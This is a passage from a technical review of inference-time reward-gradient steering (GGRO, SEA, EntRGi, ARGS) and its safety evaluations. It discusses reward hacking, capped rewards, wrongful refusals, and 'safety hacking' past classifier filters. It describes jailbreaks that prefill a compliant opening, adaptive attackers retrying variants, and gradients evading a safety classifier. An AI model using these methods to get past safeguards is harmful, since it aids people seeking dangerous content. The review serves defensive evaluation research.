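The main results of Tejaswi and colleagues happen to allow a rough version of this test. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N at a sampling temperature of 0.7 reached about the same rewards as the gradient methods at 0.1:

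| | Best-of-N: reward | Judge | APS: reward | Judge | EntRGi: reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-Bench-2 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 2.95 | 4.19 | 3.07 | 4.22 |
| JudgeBench | 1.65 | 3.91 | 1.67 | 3.89 | 1.73 | 3.94 |
| RM-Bench | 5.11 | 4.02 | 4.72 | 4.01 | 4.90 | 4.06 |

At similar rewards, the judge rated EntRGi's answers slightly above best-of-N's on all three benchmarks, and APS's about the same as best-of-N's. Raising the reward with gradients therefore seems to improve answers about as much as raising it by selection, at least at these modest levels. The difference in temperature complicates the comparison, because a lower temperature can make text more coherent whatever the reward. The comparison also doesn't cover higher rewards, which best-of-N could reach only with a great many samples.

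### Limits on how far the text can move

The likelihood term is the oldest safeguard. It can catch garbled sentences and strange token strings that happen to score well, but not fluent falsehoods, because the base model may assign a false sentence as much probability as the true one.

The KL penalty is weak against rare but very large errors in the reward. Suppose the base model gives an answer a probability of one in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. Raising the answer's probability to 1% adds about 10 points to the average reward but produces a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. At β = 1, the penalty is therefore about 0.08 points, far too small to offset the gain.

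In SEA, the term does more than limit the pursuit of reward. When Yuan and colleagues removed it, harmful answers became more common and the final reward fell. If the term were only a limit, removing it should have raised the reward. It probably also keeps the draft readable enough to survive the conversion into text and the final rewrite.

Taking only a few small gradient steps limits the distance directly, but a developer still has to find the peak, which varies with the task and the reward model. In the EntRGi experiment, the reward peaked at four steps on JudgeBench and RM-Bench but was still rising at five on Reward-Bench-2.

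Entropy gating restricts steering to positions where the base model is uncertain. This prevents many absurd changes, such as replacing the second half of a common phrase. But the tokens at these positions often determine the answer. If the base model assigns similar probabilities to "safe" and "unsafe" in the painkiller example, one wrong token can reverse the answer, and the base model will then write a fluent justification for it.

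### Capped rewards

Capping the reward removes the advantage of extreme scores. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested this with ARGS, the score-only method that adds a weighted reward to each candidate token. They steered Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare 300 of the answers with unsteered ones.

Uncapped ARGS showed no sign of hacking at a reward weight of 0.5. At larger weights of up to 2.0, it got higher rewards, but GPT-4 judged its answers better than or equal to the unsteered ones in fewer than 40% of comparisons. Capping each token's reward at 5 or 2 lowered the rewards and improved the win-or-tie rate at these larger weights, and with the cap at 2 there was no hacking at any weight tested. This is the clearest evidence for any of the safeguards, though it comes from a method without gradients.

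If rewards are capped so that every answer's reward lies between 0 and B, the KL-regularised optimum can't multiply any answer's probability by more than exp(B/β), so the KL divergence is at most B/β. With B = 2 and β = 1, the limit is 2 nats, which is less than best-of-64 allows. This bound doesn't directly apply to the ARGS experiment, where the cap applied to each token separately and only from above. At 2 nats per token, the divergence over a 128-token answer could still reach 256 nats.

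Caps also discard information, because all answers above the cap get the same score. In a test on questions from Reddit, Wang, Lin and colleagues found that a plain cap hardly changed ARGS's average reward (3.29 with the cap, 3.26 without). For controlled decoding, another score-only method, the cap lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, almost the same as the 2.95 achieved without steering.

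They therefore propose reshaping the reward below the cap with an S-shaped curve, which gives nearly the full reward to answers above a threshold that depends on the prompt and almost none to those below it. This raised the average reward to 3.40 for ARGS and 3.37 for controlled decoding. Across all their tests, GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as those from the methods without reshaping in 66.8% of comparisons.

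A hard cap on the reward would automatically stop gradient methods from optimising for reward once a draft scored above the cap, because the capped reward has a slope of zero there. In SEA and ∇-Reasoner, only the likelihood term would then keep changing the draft, moving it back towards the base model. GGRO would need a way to break ties between segments that score above the cap, and it could keep the version without a nudging token.

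The S-shaped curve suits gradients less well because it is steepest at the threshold and nearly flat far from it. With a sharpness of 2, one of the settings that worked best for Wang, Lin and colleagues, the gradient three points below the threshold would be only about 1% of its value at the threshold. The worst drafts would therefore get the least guidance. Capped and reshaped reward gradients both appear to be untested.

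### Checks with the same or another model

The reward comparisons in GGRO and ∇-Reasoner can catch errors in the gradient but not in the reward model itself. If the reward model gives a confident but made-up answer 3 points and an honest "I don't know" 1 point, the comparison will keep the made-up answer every time. The Metropolis-Hastings test has the same limitation, because its target distribution includes the reward model's errors.

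Such a check can even concentrate the reward model's errors. It rejects changes that the model scores too low and accepts those that it scores too high, so the winner's curse applies to every accepted change. Many small overestimates can accumulate in an answer with many accepted changes.

A different model can catch a reward model's mistakes, as long as it doesn't make the same ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues had three reward models rank ten answers to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and a Qwen-based Skywork model disagreed on 40.3% of pairs and ranked the same answer first for only 19.7% of prompts, where chance would give 10%. UltraRM and a Llama-based Skywork model ranked the same answer first for 35.7%. Many top scores therefore depend on which reward model is used, and a second model would often rank a different answer first.

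Agreement between a judge and a reward model is weaker evidence when the two have a common origin. The judge in the EntRGi experiments builds on Qwen2.5 and the reward models build on Qwen3, so a fault that both inherited would raise both scores. Using judges from several companies, as in SEA's test, reduces this risk, and using tests with known correct answers avoids it.

Using the judge to choose one of five step counts puts little optimisation pressure on its scores. If a developer used it to accept or reject every segment, however, it would become a second reward model, and the steering would begin to select for its errors as well.

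## Safety tests on harmful and harmless requests

A language model can fail on safety in two ways, by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. A model that refused everything would never give harmful help, but it would be useless. Safety tests therefore include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a question about killing weeds. The main safety results for reward gradients come from GGRO and SEA.

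In some of these tests, including GGRO's on HEx-PHI, the tester also starts the reply with a compliant opening such as "Sure, I can help with that", and the model must continue from there. This often gets even safety-trained models to comply with harmful requests. Yuan and colleagues explain that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and a model that writes from left to right tends to continue in the same direction.

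The attacker needs control over the start of the reply, so *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this attack as a different threat from attacks through the prompt alone. Anyone who runs an open model has that control but could also switch off the steering. Steering can therefore protect against compliant openings only where a provider runs the model and lets customers write the start of the reply.

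### GGRO on answers begun compliantly

Lin and Zhang used HEx-PHI requests covering 11 categories of harm and limited each reply to 256 tokens. For harmless requests, they used a set from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. They paired the 8-billion-parameter model with a strong reward model from the Skywork family and the 3-billion-parameter model with a weaker one.

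| Method | 8B: attack success | 8B: wrongful refusals | 3B: attack success | 3B: wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.0% | 6.0% | 67.8% | 1.6% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 64.8% | 1.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 47.1% | 1.6% | 68.6% | 0.8% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 65.9% | 0.8% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 34.9% | 1.6% | 63.5% | 0.8% |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 4.4% | 60.5% | 1.6% |
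| SEA | 42.2% | 2.0% | 64.1% | 3.2% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 59.4% | 1.2% |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, GGRO cuts attack success from 54.0% to 26.2%, so about a quarter of the attacks still work. Best-of-64 is second best at 34.3%, which is 8.1 points behind GGRO. Lin and Zhang report this lead as 8.7 points, but that is the gap to beam search. The percentages in their ablation study are consistent with a test set of 300 requests. If the set is that size, the lead over best-of-64 is about two standard errors, even without allowing for the fact that both methods answered the same requests. The lead is probably real, and the ablation without gradients supports this, since its attack success rate was also much higher than full GGRO's.

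The smaller model benefited much less, with attack success falling only from 67.8% to 59.4%. Lin and Zhang suggest that GGRO works better as models grow, but the larger model also had the better reward model. Steering the smaller model with the larger model's reward model would help separate the effects of model size and reward-model quality. The score-only methods also did poorly on the smaller model, and rejection sampling did slightly worse than no steering.

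GGRO also helped a model from another family. On the first 100 HEx-PHI requests, it reduced attack success for Qwen3-8B from 25% to 11%, while best-of-64 reduced it to 14%. This three-request difference is about as large as the variation in GGRO's own results. On the first 100 requests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GGRO scored 26% in the test of entropy thresholds and 22% in a comparison with DARWIN, a tree-search method, apparently with the same settings. DARWIN scored 45%, so GGRO's lead over it is much too large for such variation to explain.

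All of these tests used one short opening, and longer ones may be harder to resist. *J-Anchor* (2026), which describes another defence that needs no training, found that as the attacker's part of the reply gets longer, a model's tendency to refuse weakens faster than its recognition that the request is harmful. J-Anchor therefore tries to restore the refusal inside the model.

Results can also differ greatly between models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tested a defence based on training with openings of 5 to 25 tokens. Average attack success over five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but for Llama3-8B it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%. GGRO was tested on only three models.

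### Wrongful refusals

With the 8-billion-parameter model, GGRO refused 9 of the 250 harmless questions, compared with 15 for the unsteered model and one for best-of-64. GGRO's safety gains therefore don't come from refusing everything, but it does seem to refuse more harmless questions than best-of-64. If the two methods were equally likely to refuse them, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time, and the result would be even less likely if GGRO also refused the question that best-of-64 refused. A developer using this model would have to choose between fewer successful attacks with GGRO and fewer wrongful refusals with best-of-64.

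Lin and Zhang looked at the questions that GGRO refused and best-of-64 answered. Many asked for private information about fictional characters, such as Minnie Mouse's home address. They consider such refusals a minor drawback compared with the benefit of blocking more attacks, which seems fair, since there is no real address. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4, which fully refused 52% of such questions.

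The counts are approximate. Lin and Zhang detected refusals by comparing the start of each answer with a list of common refusal phrases. Röttger and colleagues labelled answers by hand because refusals take many forms. They counted a reply as compliant if it rejected a question about a fictional character as having no sensible answer. Phrase matching could count "I can't give you her address because she is fictional" as a refusal.

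It can also miss refusals with unusual wording, and it can't tell a full refusal from an answer that first refuses and then helps. Such partial refusals can be common. Llama 2 without a system prompt fully refused 14% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 15.6%. With only 1 to 15 refusals per method on the larger model, a few labelling errors could change the ranking.

Lin and Zhang describe the compliant opening only for the harmful requests, so the two columns for each model seem to come from different conditions. The results don't cover harmful requests without the opening or harmless ones with it. XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts, written as close counterparts of the safe ones, but Lin and Zhang report no results for them. Testing on those prompts would show whether GGRO distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones with nearly the same wording.

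### SEA on AdvBench

In their main test on AdvBench, Yuan and colleagues used no compliant openings. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Model | Unsteered | Best-of-64 | Best score-only method | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 65.96% | 43.85% | 24.81% (beam search) | 5.58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 50.77% | 28.27% | 22.50% (ARGS) | 6.92% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 14.42% | 8.85% | 6.00% (rejection sampling) | 3.85% |
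| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.19% (ARGS) | 0.19% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.38% | 0.00% | 0.00% (best-of-64) | 0.00% |

(The first three models had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.)

SEA makes very large gains on the two smallest base models and beats every score-only method there by a wide margin. The two models with preference training gave only four and two harmful answers without steering, and SEA reduced these to one and zero. AdvBench without an added attack is too easy for such models to show whether SEA helps. Even on the 1-billion-parameter base model, most of the improvement remained in the ablation without the reward gradient.

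Yuan and colleagues also steered with two reward models at once, one chosen for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the results with the preferred answers in HH-RLHF. With the helpfulness model alone, SEA won 82% of comparisons on helpfulness and 71% on harmlessness. With the harmlessness model alone, it won 79% and 75%, and with both it won 80% and 78%. Combining rewards is easy because the program only has to add their gradients. Oddly, the combination did better on harmlessness than the harmlessness model alone, so differences of a few points here may be noise.

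### SEA on answers begun compliantly

SEA should in theory recover from a bad opening better than a method that generates text from left to right. SEA revises all positions together, so the reward gradient can push every later token towards a refusal or a warning, whatever the reply's first words. Yuan and colleagues call this deep alignment.

The test used the first 50 AdvBench requests with compliant openings of three lengths. Attacks succeeded more often against best-of-32 as the opening got longer, especially with the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter model, while the results for SEA were stable. With a seven-token opening on the base model, the attack success rate was about 86% lower against SEA than against best-of-32. On the instruction-tuned model, no attacks succeeded against SEA at any length, though zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about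 6%.

To examine the mechanism, Yuan and colleagues listed the ten tokens at each position whose probability SEA had increased most. Words such as "cannot", "illegal" and "unethical" appeared in these lists throughout the answer. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because a token's probability can rise more than most others and still be very low. A bad opening also still has some influence on the rest of the answer, since it affects the base model's likelihoods and the shortlist from which SEA picks tokens.

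Another possible explanation is SEA's final rewrite, which starts a new reply. If the program doesn't repeat the compliant opening there, a safety-trained model has a second chance to refuse. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether they repeated it. Best-of-32 had no rewrite step, so adding the same one would test this explanation.

Lin and Zhang got much worse results for SEA with a compliant opening. Attack success was 42.2% on their 8-billion-parameter model, well above best-of-64, and 64.1% on their 3-billion-parameter model, only slightly below the unsteered rate. The small sample of 50 can't account for such a large difference. The number of chains may explain part of it, as in the helpfulness tests, and the two groups also used different requests, models and judges. SEA's protection against compliant openings evidently doesn't carry over to every setting.

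Yuan and colleagues report no test of wrongful refusals. In Lin and Zhang's test, SEA reduced wrongful refusals from 15 to 5 on the larger model and increased them from 4 to 8 on the smaller one. Refusing too often doesn't seem to be SEA's main problem.

### What the judges measure

Both groups judged the answers with automatic classifiers that played no part in the steering. Lin and Zhang used Llama Guard 3, which checks an answer against 14 categories of unsafe content. Yuan and colleagues used a smaller classifier based on Longformer, a network for long texts. Neither group reports checking the classifiers' judgments against human ones.

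A classifier that checks only for harm will also pass answers that are evasive, confused or useless. This matters most for SEA, which often damages the writing. But some of its safe answers are clearly sensible. In one example, the unsteered model and best-of-64 both produced explanations of ways to manipulate stock prices, while SEA produced an answer saying that manipulation is illegal and harms investors.

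Llama Guard can also pass answers that another classifier labels harmful. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, collected answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 714 adversarial prompts. The classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, labeled unsafe about 9% of the answers that Llama Guard 3 rated at least 95% likely to be safe. If the same share of the answers that passed in GGRO's test were counted as unsafe, its attack success rate would rise from 26% to about 33%. The other methods' rates would rise too, so the ranking wouldn't necessarily change.

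The reward model's training also affects what these tests can show. GGRO pairs its larger Llama model with a reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained this reward model on 26 million preference pairs, taken from a pool of more than 40 public sources, and they list safety among its strengths. Preference data of this kind often include harmful requests for which annotators preferred a refusal. If these data did, GGRO's result shows that the gradient can pass on a preference for refusals that the reward model had already learned, but not that steering can prevent kinds of harm missing from the training data.

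However, best-of-64 used the same reward model and reduced wrongful refusals from 15 to 1, so the reward model must usually score a helpful answer to a harmless question above a refusal.

SEA's results also depend on how well the reward model handles safety. Replacing the usual reward model with a weaker one nearly doubled SEA's rate of harmful answers. The weaker model scored 86.8 on the safety part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 92.7 for the usual one.

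### Selecting answers behind a safety filter

A developer might try to make steering safer by adding a filter that discards any answer whose safety-classifier score is below a pass mark. The program would then return whichever remaining answer scores highest on a separate reward. Wachi and colleagues studied this arrangement with best-of-N. They use the term safety hacking for cases in which the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

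Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and get higher rewards than any safe answer. The program will return one of these answers if it draws any, and the chance of that is 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500.

More samples cause safety hacking only if the unsafe answers that slip through have the highest rewards. In a simulation with equally large reward errors for safe and unsafe answers, safety hacking fell to zero by 32 samples. When the errors were larger for unsafe answers, safety hacking rose from 2% with one sample to almost 100% with 8,192.

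With the Qwen model's answers, the outcome depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the filter and treated the HarmBench classifier's verdict as the truth:

| Reward model | Unsafe with 1 sample | Unsafe with 256 samples | No safe answer available | Unsafe answer outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

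(The last two columns split the 256-sample rate by cause and don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

With Beaver, unsafe answers became more common as the number of samples grew, mainly because they outscored safe answers that had also passed. With Skywork, they became less common. The Skywork result is encouraging for GGRO, which used the same reward model on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. But the experiment covers only answers that Qwen writes without steering, and gradient steering can produce answers that ordinary sampling almost never would.

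Wachi and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any way of choosing among the passing answers:

chance of an unsafe answer ≤ κ + √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

κ is the unsafe share of the base model's passing answers. C is the coverage measure from Huang and colleagues' theorem, but here it compares the returned answers with the base model's passing ones. If κ is 1% and C is 2, the limit is 11%. If C is 100 instead, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. C is unknown for GGRO and SEA and could be very large.

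A sampler that keeps C small isn't always safer in practice. Wachi and colleagues built one that returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time with the Skywork reward model and 256 samples, compared with 6.8% for filtered best-of-N. Staying close to the passing answers limits the harm from a bad reward model but also reduces the benefit of a good one.

Their theory assumes independent samples, so it doesn't cover gradient methods. They note that methods that repeatedly steer towards high scores may exploit a filter's errors more strongly, but their results don't show this. Using the safety classifier as the reward could be even riskier. The gradient would point to the changes that raise the safety score fastest, and these might remove the words the classifier flags while keeping the harmful content. There are no published results for GGRO or SEA with a safety filter or with such a reward.

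### Adaptive attackers, misuse and deployment

Neither Lin and Zhang nor Yuan and colleagues report tests with an attacker who adapts to the steering. Their requests and openings were fixed in advance, while a real attacker could try many variants and keep the ones that work. If each variant independently had a 26% chance of success, ten variants would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests may fail against GGRO in any wording, but a success rate based on one attempt per request can still greatly understate the risk. An attacker could also look for openings after which the base model is confident, because GGRO would then intervene in fewer places.

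A reward model that gives high scores to harmful answers would steer the base model towards such answers. Tejaswi and colleagues acknowledge that better control over a model's output could help people generate harmful content, and they recommend extra quality checks when developers deploy such methods. Yuan and colleagues built SEA's code partly on COLD-Attack, which uses a similar approach to get around a model's safety training.

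The safety evidence for GGRO and SEA comes entirely from benchmarks. Neither Lin and Zhang nor Yuan and colleagues report any deployed use of their methods.
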